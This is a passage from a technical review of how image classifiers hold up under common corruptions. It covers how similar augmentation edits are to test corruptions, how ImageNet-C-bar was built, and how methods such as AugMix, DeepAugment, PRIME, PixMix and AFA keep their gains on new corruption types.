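Mintun and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping AugMix's set of edits and changing only which random draws the network was trained on. They drew 100,000 AugMix transforms and sorted them by their distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The sorted list cycled through the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so its first 75 transforms were the nearest ones to each combination. They then trained each network on a fixed subset taken from the top of the list, from the bottom or at random.

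About 1,000 random transforms were enough to match ordinary AugMix training, which gives nearly every one of the 5 million images its own transform. About 100 transforms were enough to beat it by around one percentage point when they were the ones most similar to the test corruptions. Training on the least similar transforms did about five points worse.

The gain is only one point, even though these networks saw nothing but the best-matched edits. This agrees with the mixture experiment, where a network needed similar examples only occasionally. Mintun and colleagues conclude that a method can sample its most useful edits less often to make room for edits that resemble other corruptions. This supports Yin and colleagues' advice to use more diverse edits, since a broad set is more likely to include something close to each corruption.

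The five-point loss is harder to interpret. Transforms far from all 75 combinations probably include the most extreme ones, and heavily garbled pictures may be poor training material for any test. Part of the loss could then come from the quality of the pictures rather than their dissimilarity to the corruptions. Picking the nearest transforms also requires access to the test corruptions, so the experiment is only a diagnostic, and a network trained this way has no valid score on the benchmark.

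Mintun and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit requires learning. They took a network with ordinary training, left its weights alone, and used images edited with each scheme to recompute only the means and variances that batch normalisation estimates during training. The MSD still correlated with the error, though less strongly than after full training. Some of the benefit of a similar edit therefore seems to come from correcting simple statistics inside the network. Mummadi and colleagues found something comparable when they adjusted only the scale and shift values of a network's normalisation layers.

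### What the features assume

Mintun and colleagues call these distances "perceptual similarity", although the features come from a classifier rather than from human vision. Such distances often agree with people's judgements, and some researchers have improved the agreement. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes DreamSim, which its developers fine-tuned on a large set of human similarity judgements, as the best current neural measure.

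Human judgement may be the wrong standard for predicting a network's errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on salt-and-pepper noise barely improved performance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. A distance tuned to human vision would presumably place them close together and wrongly predict a benefit. An ordinary classifier's features at least come from the kind of system whose errors we want to predict. The VGG column in the table shows that the exact network matters little, although both networks learned the same ten categories from the same photographs.

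Modas and colleagues applied the nearest-sample idea to larger images and compared pictures individually instead of averaging over them, which keeps opposite changes from cancelling out. They made 100 altered copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then found the copy nearest to each corrupted version of the same photograph. They measured distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors from SimCLRv2, a network that learns without labels. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for the unedited photographs, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for their own method, PRIME. Without the blending step, the distances rose to 20.6 for AugMix and 10.6 for PRIME.

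PRIME also labels 55.0% of ImageNet-C images correctly, compared with 48.3% for AugMix. Modas and colleagues suggest that the smaller distance may explain this, but two methods are too few to establish a trend. SimCLRv2 learns to give similar outputs for cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of a picture, so its features probably understate differences in colour and blur. Mintun and colleagues avoided this by training their feature network with routine edits only.

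Work outside corruption research also supports measuring distance to the nearest training sample. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator to make training sets and increasingly different test sets that looked almost the same to people. They measured each shift as the average distance from a test image to its nearest training image. For many networks, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to this distance. Training with random edits reduced the drop, but around 10% remained. Friedman and Chowers suggest that edits help by widening the range of images a network sees, which would bring the nearest training image closer.

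### Gaps in the measure

The MSD describes a set of edits, so it can't account for other parts of a training method. For example, AugMix's Jensen-Shannon loss lowers the error on CIFAR-10-C by about two points without changing the training images. Mintun and colleagues also say the measure does not cover more complicated methods such as Stylized-ImageNet.

The MSD can also misjudge corruptions. When the researchers used the same feature space to choose dissimilar corruptions for a new benchmark, one of those selected was "blue noise sample", which is much like impulse noise in concept. They suspect the features separate the two because one has dark pixels and the other bright ones. On the CIFAR-10 version of the new benchmark, the MSD again predicted errors well for many corruptions but poorly for some, such as inverse sparkles.

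### Similarity measured from behaviour

One can avoid choosing a feature space by training on one corruption and testing on another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, define the robustness $R_c^m$ of a model $m$ to a corruption $c$ as its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. For two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train a standard model on clean images, a model $m_1$ that also sees $c_1$, and a model $m_2$ that also sees $c_2$. The overlapping score is

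$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the gain in robustness to one corruption from training on the other, divided by the gain from training on the first corruption itself. Suppose training on defocus blur raises robustness to glass blur from 0.4 to 0.6, while training on glass blur raises it to 0.9. The first fraction is $0.2/0.5=0.4$. If the second is 0.5, the overlap is their average, 0.45. A score of 1 means that, on average, training on one corruption improves robustness to the other as much as training on the other directly, and 0 means that it gives no improvement.

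On 100 ImageNet categories, the scores were very similar for a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121. The noise types overlapped strongly with one another, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped significantly, as the frequency account predicts. This measure is more direct than the MSD because it is based on the effects of training, but scoring the 15 corruptions took 30 models and two weeks on one GPU. It also gives only one number for each pair, which hides cases where training on one corruption helps with the other but not the reverse.

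Laugros and colleagues then looked for corruptions that had no overlap with any of the 15 in ImageNet-C, and found two. One covers the edges of the picture with a uniform border, and the other hides a random square. They tested published ResNet-50 models on both and measured errors relative to AlexNet's, as in the mCE.

| Training | Border | Hidden square |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary images | 56 | 69 |
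| AugMix | 50 | 63 |
| Adversarial noise, 3-by-3 clumps | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four robust models did worse than the ordinary one on both corruptions. DeepAugment, which has the lowest mCE of the four on ImageNet-C, did worst. The fourth, AugMix, gained three points on the border and nothing on the hidden square. It may have done better on the border because its rotations, shifts and shears leave empty areas at the edges of training pictures.

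## ImageNet-C-bar: the same models on dissimilar corruptions

ImageNet-C-bar is a second set of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Mintun and colleagues chose its ten corruption types to be unlike the 15 in ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training makes about as many errors on one set as on the other, so a training method that improves robustness in general should help about equally on both. Every method they tested helped less on the new set. AutoAugment kept about two thirds of its ImageNet-C gain, and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth.

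When they introduced DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that its edits and AugMix's do not overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar tests how far that separation ensures that gains on ImageNet-C carry over to other corruptions. Its ten corruption types allow a broader check than the two outside corruptions that Laugros and colleagues used.

### Choosing the ten corruptions

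Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 candidate corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online. The candidates include warps, blurs, colour shifts, added noise and objects that cover part of the picture. Each comes in ten strengths, and a person can still interpret the picture at all of them.

Picking the candidates that lie farthest from ImageNet-C would probably just have picked the harshest ones, since a badly distorted picture tends to be far from everything. The selection therefore holds difficulty constant. The *Supplemental Material* by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie describes the steps:

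1. For each candidate type, form seven groups of five strengths. In each group, the error of an ordinary network should spread from mildest to strongest about as widely as it does on ImageNet-C.
2. Combine ten groups, each from a different type, into a candidate benchmark. Keep it only if the ordinary network's average error is within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. Measure how far each candidate benchmark lies from ImageNet-C.
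4. Rank the 30 types by how much they contribute, on average, to that distance.
5. Repeat the procedure five times, average the contributions and keep the top ten types.
6. Several combinations of strengths may remain for these ten types. Use the one whose average error is closest to that on ImageNet-C.

Write $\mathbb{C}_{\text{new}}$ for the 50 pairs of type and severity in a candidate benchmark, and $\mathbb{C}_{\text{IN-C}}$ for the 75 pairs in ImageNet-C. The distance in step 3 is

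$$d(\mathbb{C}_{\text{new}},\mathbb{C}_{\text{IN-C}})=\mathbb{E}_{c\in\mathbb{C}_{\text{new}}}\left[\min_{c'\in\mathbb{C}_{\text{IN-C}}}d_{\text{MMD}}(c,c')\right],$$

where $d_{\text{MMD}}$ is the distance between the average effects of two corruptions on a trained network's features. Suppose a new corruption is 4 units from brightness, 9 from fog and 12 from Gaussian noise, with everything else farther away. It counts as 4, however far it is from the others. A type therefore scores well only if it is far from every corruption in ImageNet-C, including the nearest.

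Choosing ten types out of 30 and one of seven groups for each gives more than 8 quadrillion possible benchmarks, so the researchers sampled 100,000. For ImageNet, they computed the features with a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, using 10,000 random pairs of images and corruptions.

They chose the ten types before testing any augmentation method on them, and the selection used no augmentation beyond the feature network's default edits. They therefore could not have picked types because a particular method failed on them. But the selection favours those of the 30 candidates that least resemble ImageNet-C, so a typical new corruption is probably more like ImageNet-C than these ten are, and gains on it may shrink less.

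The same procedure with CIFAR-10 images, which they repeated ten times, gave a different list. Half of the types are in both sets.

| In both sets | ImageNet-C-bar only | CIFAR-10-C-bar only |
|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | Plasma noise | Circular motion blur |
| Brown noise | Perlin noise | Transverse chromatic aberration |
| Checkerboard | Single frequency noise | Lines |
| Sparkles | Concentric sine waves | Pinch and twirl |
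| Inverse sparkle | Caustic refraction | Ripple |

Checkerboard hides parts of the picture. Concentric sine waves overlay rings, caustic refraction imitates light through rippling water, and Perlin, plasma and brown noise vary mostly at coarse scales. The *Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* classes six of the ImageNet types as noise and four as digital, so the set has no blur or weather corruptions. It also includes none of the candidate colour filters.

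*Dissimilar* here means far apart in one network's features. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), which reports average accuracy on both benchmarks, describes the ten types as perceptually dissimilar but conceptually similar to those in ImageNet-C. That description fits blue noise sample, which works much like impulse noise, but seems less apt for a checkerboard. Plain blue noise ranked near the bottom of the 30 candidates for ImageNet, so it was close to the existing noise types in the network's features.

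### How much of each gain remained

All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s. Mintun and colleagues applied every corruption in memory. The errors are plain averages over corruption types and severities, not scaled by AlexNet's errors. A method's gain is the ordinary network's error minus the method's error, in points. The last column is the gain on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the gain on ImageNet-C.

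| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Adversarial noise, 3-by-3 clumps | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
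| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

The gains shrink by very different amounts, but none disappears. AugMix and Patch Gaussian are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points ahead on ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian falls from fifth of the seven methods to last. Its remaining gain of 1.1 points is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because each score is an average over five training runs that differ by only a few tenths of a point.

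Mintun and colleagues report how much each network's error rises from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar. The rise is 7.3 points for both Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, but the combination still has by far the lowest error on ImageNet-C-bar. Its gain on ImageNet-C was also much larger, so it is fairer to compare the share of its gain that each network keeps.

They also observe that the methods with more varied edits (AutoAugment, AugMix, Stylized-ImageNet and DeepAugment) carried over better. The share of its gain that each method keeps mostly fits this pattern, and Patch Gaussian, which trains on a single kind of distortion, did worst. Stylized-ImageNet is an exception. Its error rises less than that of adversarial noise training, but it keeps only a third of its gain, compared with 41% for adversarial noise training.

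### Models that do not rely on augmentation

The ten new types might be harder for any network better than an ordinary ResNet-50. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five published models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as a better design or more training data. Gains are again relative to the ordinary ResNet-50.

| Model | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
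|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, first trained on web images with hashtags as labels | 38.1% | 39.2% | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0, a small, efficient design | 55.7% | 53.4% | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student, which adds images labelled by another network | 52.1% | 52.2% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| ResNeSt-50, a ResNet with an attention mechanism | 44.4% | 41.6% | 13.7 | 16.1 |

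Three of the five did better on the new set, one did slightly worse and one stayed within 0.1 points. All seven augmentation-trained networks had higher error on it. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C-bar is not harder in general, and that the increases in error have something to do with the augmentation methods.

The control does not show that similarity between training pictures and test corruptions caused the losses, because designers of robust training methods may keep the version that scores best on ImageNet-C. Designers of general-purpose networks have less reason to do so. Robust methods would then score lower on new corruptions even if similarity played no part. The earlier experiment with 512 sets of edits is better evidence for similarity, because nobody had picked those sets for their scores. The control group also includes some augmentation, which Noisy Student combines with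 a new training procedure.

### Which corruptions account for the gains

The results behind these averages differ widely between corruption types. The table gives the error on each type in per cent. "Adv. noise" is adversarial noise training with clumps, and "Deep" is DeepAugment.

| Corruption | Ordinary | AutoAugment | Stylized | AugMix | Patch Gaussian | Adv. noise | Deep | Deep and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
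| Blue noise sample | 68.6 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 35.8 | 41.7 | 34.9 |
| Single frequency noise | 79.0 | 78.8 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 76.7 | 63.7 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 86.5 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 69.7 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 46.1 | 48.5 | 56.9 | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 34.5 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 35.2 |
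| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 33.8 | 35.3 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | 36.1 | 37.0 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Inverse sparkle | 76.7 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 39.8 |

Every method lowered the error on blue noise sample, by between 8 and 34 points. Hardly any improved on sparkles or inverse sparkle. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on single frequency noise but by only about two on inverse sparkle.

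Mintun and colleagues also recalculated the averages without blue noise sample and checkerboard, to show how much the result depends on which corruption types are included. The ordinary network then has an error of 57.4%, compared with 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.3% for AutoAugment, so the gains of both methods almost disappear. AugMix is still about three points better than the ordinary network, at 54.3%. Based on the published scores, DeepAugment has an error of 51.9% and its combination with AugMix 49.8%, so they keep gains of 5.5 and 7.6 points.

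Blue noise sample resembles impulse noise, so it is a doubtful example of a dissimilar corruption, and that is a good reason to leave it out. The case for leaving out checkerboard is weaker. AutoAugment had the largest gain on it, and dropping a corruption after seeing which method does well on it biases the comparison against that method. Dropping checkerboard makes little difference for Patch Gaussian, which gained less than a point on it. Nearly all of the advantage Patch Gaussian loses when both are left out came from blue noise sample.

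The reason AutoAugment does well on checkerboard is uncertain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that only its geometric edits leave the training pictures with empty areas that resemble the hidden squares. However, AugMix also rotates, shifts and shears its copies of each picture, and it gained 3.3 points on checkerboard compared with AutoAugment's 5.6. Blending the copies may fill in some of the empty space and weaken the effect.

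The selection procedure chooses corruptions that are far from those in ImageNet-C, but they may still be close to a particular method's training images. A method can therefore do well on ImageNet-C-bar for the same reason it does well on ImageNet-C, because some of its edits to the training images happen to resemble the test corruptions.

Most of the larger gains that remain come from the corruptions in the first three rows of the table, which account for 86% of AugMix's total improvement over the ordinary network and nearly all of DeepAugment's. Over the other seven types, the ordinary network's average error is 49.3%. AutoAugment and AugMix both reach 48.2%, DeepAugment reaches 49.0%, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix does best at 47.2%. Stylized-ImageNet (50.6%), Patch Gaussian (49.5%) and adversarial noise training (51.9%) do worse than the ordinary network.

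This grouping was also made after seeing the results, but all three types add repeated or grainy patterns. Mintun and colleagues treat single frequency noise and concentric sine waves as corruptions of fine detail. The results are roughly what the frequency account by Yin and colleagues predicts, with gains on fine patterns and some losses on coarse ones. Adversarial noise training, for example, raised the error on plasma noise by 3.8 points and on brown noise by 3.5.

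On this reading, robustness to noise carries over to other fine patterns even when they are far from noise in a network's feature space. The gains would then reflect more than overfitting to 15 particular corruptions, though they fall well short of general robustness.

### Results on small images

CIFAR-10-C-bar gives a similar picture. The networks are WideResNets, and each score is an average over ten training runs.

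| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-10-C-bar | Gain on CIFAR-10-C | Gain on CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | | |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 10.0 | 3.3 |

Gains survived better here than on ImageNet. AutoAugment kept 80% of its gain, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian 33%. Patch Gaussian's remaining gain again comes from the blue noise sample corruption, on which its error fell from 42.9% to 9.0%. Its error on the other nine types averages 25.5%, against 25.4% for ordinary training. This is largely because its error rose from 42.9% to 59.5% on transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that shifts the colours of an image against each other.

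AugMix did better than ordinary training on nine of the ten types, all but brown noise. On circular motion blur, it cut the error from 11.8% to 5.9%. That type is on the list of dissimilar corruptions, but AugMix's overlaid copies can look like motion blur, so some of AugMix's advantage on this set may also come from training on similar pictures.

### Caveats about the comparison

Mintun and colleagues downloaded the networks for adversarial noise training, DeepAugment, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix from the papers that introduced them. There is one network for each, trained with its own recipe. They trained the other ImageNet networks themselves, five times each, with a common recipe except for Stylized-ImageNet. For that method, they started from a trained network and used both original and stylized images for half as many passes. They also made a new stylized copy of ImageNet for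 each of its five runs.

Differences in training recipe matter most when comparing methods. AugMix leads adversarial noise training by 1.5 points on ImageNet-C-bar, which is less than the gaps between published baselines for an ordinary ResNet-50. The change in one network's error between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar is more reliable, because the network is the same in both tests. But the share of a method's gain that carries over also depends on the baseline. If a better recipe accounts for two points of DeepAugment's gain on both sets, the method itself keeps 4.7 points of a 9.5-point gain, or 49% instead of 58%.

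Applying the corruptions in memory probably affects Patch Gaussian more than the others. Its gain was 8.8 points in memory, but only 4.4 when Rusak and colleagues tested it on the released, compressed files. The two tests used differently trained networks, so compression may not explain the whole difference. If compression explains most of it, a comparison based on the released files would have shown a much smaller fall in the gain, from about 4 points to 1.

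Similarity between training images and test corruptions does not easily explain the result for Stylized-ImageNet. Its pictures look nothing like any of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, yet two thirds of its gain disappeared on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues' minimal sample distance does not cover this method. They suggest that repainting mainly changes texture and so helps mostly against corruptions of fine detail, which are rarer in ImageNet-C-bar. The improvement on single frequency noise and concentric sine waves supports this, but they did not test it directly.

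The main table lists the rise in AugMix's error from CIFAR-10-C to CIFAR-10-C-bar as 5.9 points, while the supplement gives 4.9. The error rates are 11.1% and 16.0% in both places, so 4.9 is right. The supplement appears to have swapped the labels for sparkles and inverse sparkle on ImageNet. According to the main text, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix gained only 2.3 points on inverse sparkle, which agrees with the main table.

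### Splitting the corruption types

Mintun and colleagues propose that researchers split corruption types into a tuning set and a test set, as they already do with images. Even when researchers hold out test images, designers can still choose, from one version to the next, the edits that happen to suit the 15 corruptions.

Under the proposal, a designer could apply both sets of corruptions to the same 50,000 validation photographs. The designer would compare versions of a method on the tuning types and choose one before measuring it on the test types. The two sets have to be dissimilar, but some of the four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning nearly duplicate test corruptions.

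ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar could already serve as such a pair. On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian have errors of 49.2% and 49.3%, too close to choose between them. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix's error is over four points lower. But a designer who picks AugMix because of this result has used ImageNet-C-bar for tuning, and needs a third set for a fair final score.

A published test set also loses value as people design methods with it in mind. The selection procedure partly solves this because anyone can run it again with new candidate corruption types. Mintun and colleagues suggest checking models on newly generated sets before relying on the models. The new candidates would need to come from outside the original 30, since the ten most distant of those are already in use.

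Ten corruption types are too few to measure average gains precisely. AugMix's change in accuracy over ordinary training ranges from a loss of 1.3 points on brown noise to a gain of 25.4 on blue noise sample. If we treat the ten types as a random sample of possible corruptions, its average gain of 5.3 points has a standard error of about 2.6. Patch Gaussian's average gain is 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.9, so it may not help on new corruptions at all. The types are not a random sample, so these standard errors are only a rough guide, but the uncertainty is clearly much larger than the differences of a few tenths of a point between training runs.

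Halving that standard error would take about four times as many corruption types, or 40. Testing on them in memory would take a lot of computation. The slowest corruptions took Mintun and colleagues up to six hours on 80 processors for a single type and severity, although most of that work needs doing only once if the corrupted images are saved.

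## Whether gains carry to other corruptions and to real photographs

In the 2021 comparison, no training method kept more than about two thirds of its ImageNet-C gain on ImageNet-C-bar. Two later methods, PixMix and AFA, gained at least as much on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C. However, both train networks on images with patterns laid over them, and several of ImageNet-C-bar's ten corruptions are overlaid patterns. There is less evidence on real degraded photographs, and it is mixed.

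### Later methods on both test sets

PRIME, the method by Modas and colleagues that blends random filters, warps and colour changes, got 55.0% of ImageNet-C images right and 49.6% of ImageNet-C-bar images. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 39.2% and 40.0%. PRIME therefore gained 15.8 points on the first set and 9.6 on the second, which is about the same share as DeepAugment kept. (The paper's main table gives the ordinary network 38.1% on ImageNet-C, but its scores for the 15 types average 39.1%.)

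Keeping whichever version of a method scores best on ImageNet-C could make its gain shrink like this. That explanation is less likely for PRIME, because Modas and colleagues set the strength of each edit by eye, making it as strong as they could while the object stayed recognisable. PRIME's gains were also spread more evenly across corruptions than those of earlier methods. Most of the gains in the 2021 comparison came from the blue noise sample, single frequency noise and concentric sine waves corruptions. On the other seven corruptions, PRIME gained 5.3 points on average, compared with 3.1 for DeepAugment and 2.0 for AugMix in the same test.

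Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, blended training photographs with unrelated pictures. They downloaded 14,230 fractals, intricate patterns that repeat at different scales, from an art website. They added 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images computed to excite particular units in a network's early layers as strongly as possible. PixMix alters each training photograph as follows:

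1. Half of the time, apply a simple edit such as rotating or posterizing.
2. Pick a number of blending rounds from 0 to 4.
3. In each round, blend the current picture with a freshly edited copy of the photograph or with a picture from the collection, either by adding or by multiplying the pixel values.
4. Keep the photograph's label.

PixMix lowered a ResNet-50's plain error by almost 17 points on ImageNet-C-bar, from 61.0% to 44.3%, and by about 10 points on ImageNet-C. The published ImageNet-C scores can't be compared directly with the ImageNet-C-bar errors because they are mCE, which is relative to AlexNet. PixMix lowered mCE from 78.2 to 65.8. Multiplying the corruption error for each type by AlexNet's error on that type converts this to a drop in plain error from about 62.0% to 51.5%.

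Three corruption types account for 60% of the larger gain. The error fell from 86% to 48% on concentric sine waves, from 80% to 47% on single frequency noise and from 77% to 48% on plasma noise. Fractals and feature visualisations often consist of stripes or repeated textures, which probably prepares a network for such patterns. Results on small images support this explanation. CIFAR-10-C-bar contains none of the three types, and PixMix gained less on it (12.8 points) than on the original corruptions (16.9 points). PixMix kept 76% of its gain, and AugMix kept 71%.

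Mixup, which averages pairs of photographs, also gained more on ImageNet-C-bar (6.0 points) than on ImageNet-C (about 4.5), so training with almost any overlaid picture may help on a test made largely of overlays. But PixMix improved on all ten corruption types, by at least four points each, so its gain does not depend entirely on a few types that happen to resemble its training images.

Hendrycks and colleagues also list ImageNet-C-bar errors for networks trained on noise, but these look like copying errors. For both adversarial noise training (61.0%) and speckle-noise training (62.1%), the table gives the same error on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-R, a test of artworks and other renditions. The 61.0% also equals the ordinary network's error on ImageNet-C-bar, which would mean that adversarial noise training kept none of its gain. The 2021 result, in which it kept about 41% of its gain,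 is safer to use.

### Training on waves

*Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) introduces AFA, which adds striped wave patterns to the training images, with a separate pattern for each colour. Yin and colleagues had earlier used such waves for their heat maps. AFA draws the strength of each wave at random, so most are mild and a few are very strong.

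The pictures look so unnatural that they upset batch normalisation, which relies on running averages of the network's internal values. AFA therefore uses a second set of normalisation layers for the wave images. The loss is the average of two ordinary classification losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACE}}=\frac12\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\hat y,y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y^a,y)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $\hat y$ the prediction for the photograph with any other edits, and $y^a$ the prediction for the wave image. Sending the wave images through the ordinary layers raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 32.9% to 33.3% and lowered its clean accuracy by 2.2 points. With the separate layers, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose to 35.9% and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

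The table compares the three studies. All networks are ResNet-50s, and gains are in percentage points over the ordinary network in the same study. The ImageNet-C gains in the PixMix study are calculated from rounded scores.

| Study | Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modas and colleagues | AugMix | 9.1 | 6.5 | 71% |
| Modas and colleagues | DeepAugment | 13.4 | 8.3 | 62% |
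| Modas and colleagues | PRIME | 15.8 | 9.6 | 61% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Stylized-ImageNet | 6.0 | 3.4 | 56% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AugMix | 5.9 | 4.5 | 76% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | PixMix | 10.4 | 16.7 | 160% |
| Vaish and colleagues | AugMix | 4.2 | 4.7 | 112% |
| Vaish and colleagues | PRIME | 10.0 | 6.5 | 65% |
| Vaish and colleagues | AFA | 7.0 | 7.7 | 110% |
| Vaish and colleagues | PRIME and AFA | 14.7 | 14.3 | 97% |

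Adding AFA to PRIME nearly closes the gap, and the combined network classifies about 54% of the images in each set correctly. But the single frequency noise in ImageNet-C-bar appears to be much the same kind of pattern as AFA's training waves. Vaish and colleagues mark one of their comparison methods, TrivialAugment, as overlapping with ImageNet-C and report no other overlaps. They also tested APR-SP, an earlier method that edits the wave patterns in images. It gained 3.7 points on ImageNet-C and 6.0 on ImageNet-C-bar, which suggests that frequency-based training particularly suits ImageNet-C-bar.

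The share of a gain that is kept is a rough measure. AugMix kept 60% of its gain in the 2021 comparison and between 71% and 112% in the three later studies. The studies used different AugMix networks. Hendrycks and colleagues trained theirs without the Jensen-Shannon loss, and the one Vaish and colleagues trained is five points less accurate on ImageNet-C than the released version. General improvements in training can also raise the share. When Modas and colleagues trained a PRIME network on 100 ImageNet categories for 50% longer, its accuracy rose by 0.9 points on both sets. PRIME's share is more consistent, at 61% and 65% for two networks, although the second scores almost six points lower on ImageNet-C.

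Researchers now often test on both sets, but the headline figures still come from ImageNet-C and its small-image versions. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* uses both kinds of corruption for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but the results its abstract claims as the best so far (93.5%, 74.9% and 50.9%, respectively) are all on the original corruptions.

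### Gains from changing the network's filters

Most of these methods alter the training images. *Suppress and Diversify* instead alters the network's filters, the small grids of weights that detect patterns in an image. The paper first measures how much each filter's output changes under corruption, relative to the change in the image. In a ResNet-18, the share of stable outputs falls from the early layers to the later ones, so the method works on the first stage of the network:

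1. Between early passes through the training data, compare the first stage's outputs for clean images and for copies with altered contrast and added noise.
2. Remember the set of filters whose outputs differ least, with some preference for later versions.
3. After five such steps, keep the most stable half of that set.
4. Replace the other half with copies of the stable filters that are flipped or transposed and have their channels shuffled, then continue ordinary training.

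In the paper's main ImageNet comparison, the method lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C (from 76.7 to 72.4) but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar (from 79.4 to 78.2). Clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Over the 11 combinations of network and training recipe in the table, the average reduction in error was 3.7 points on ImageNet-C and 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. Four of the 11 got worse on ImageNet-C-bar, including a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, whose error rose by 0.6 points there even though it fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-C.

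The paper also tests new photographs separately from new corruptions. ImageNetV2 is a set of newly collected photographs of the same categories, and ImageNetV2-C applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types to them. The average reduction on ImageNetV2-C was 3.0 points, about four fifths of the ImageNet-C gain, compared with less than a third on ImageNet-C-bar. The gains therefore carried over well to new photographs but poorly to new types of corruption. This also means the paper's main summary score looks better than it should, because two of the four tests it averages use the same 15 corruption types.

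The contrast change and noise in step 1 overlap with ImageNet-C, which may explain part of the gain. It cannot explain all of it, because the method also helped with other kinds of altered copies. A ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 32.9% to 34.9% with contrast and noise, 34.8% with coarse patterns, and 33.8% with solarizing.

On 100 ImageNet categories, the paper tested four other networks, mostly small transformers. The average reduction was 0.8 points on ImageNet-C and 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar, and one network got worse on each set. Chance in training could easily produce differences this small, so they are weak evidence that the gap has closed for these designs.

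### Which corruptions the test leaves out

Before ImageNet-C-bar, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici had already criticized the choice of 15 types in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019). They objected that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no occlusion (hiding part of the object), translation or rotation. They proposed that a better list should cover most of the distortions found in practice, that each distortion should harm an ordinary network's performance, and that no two should test the same ability.

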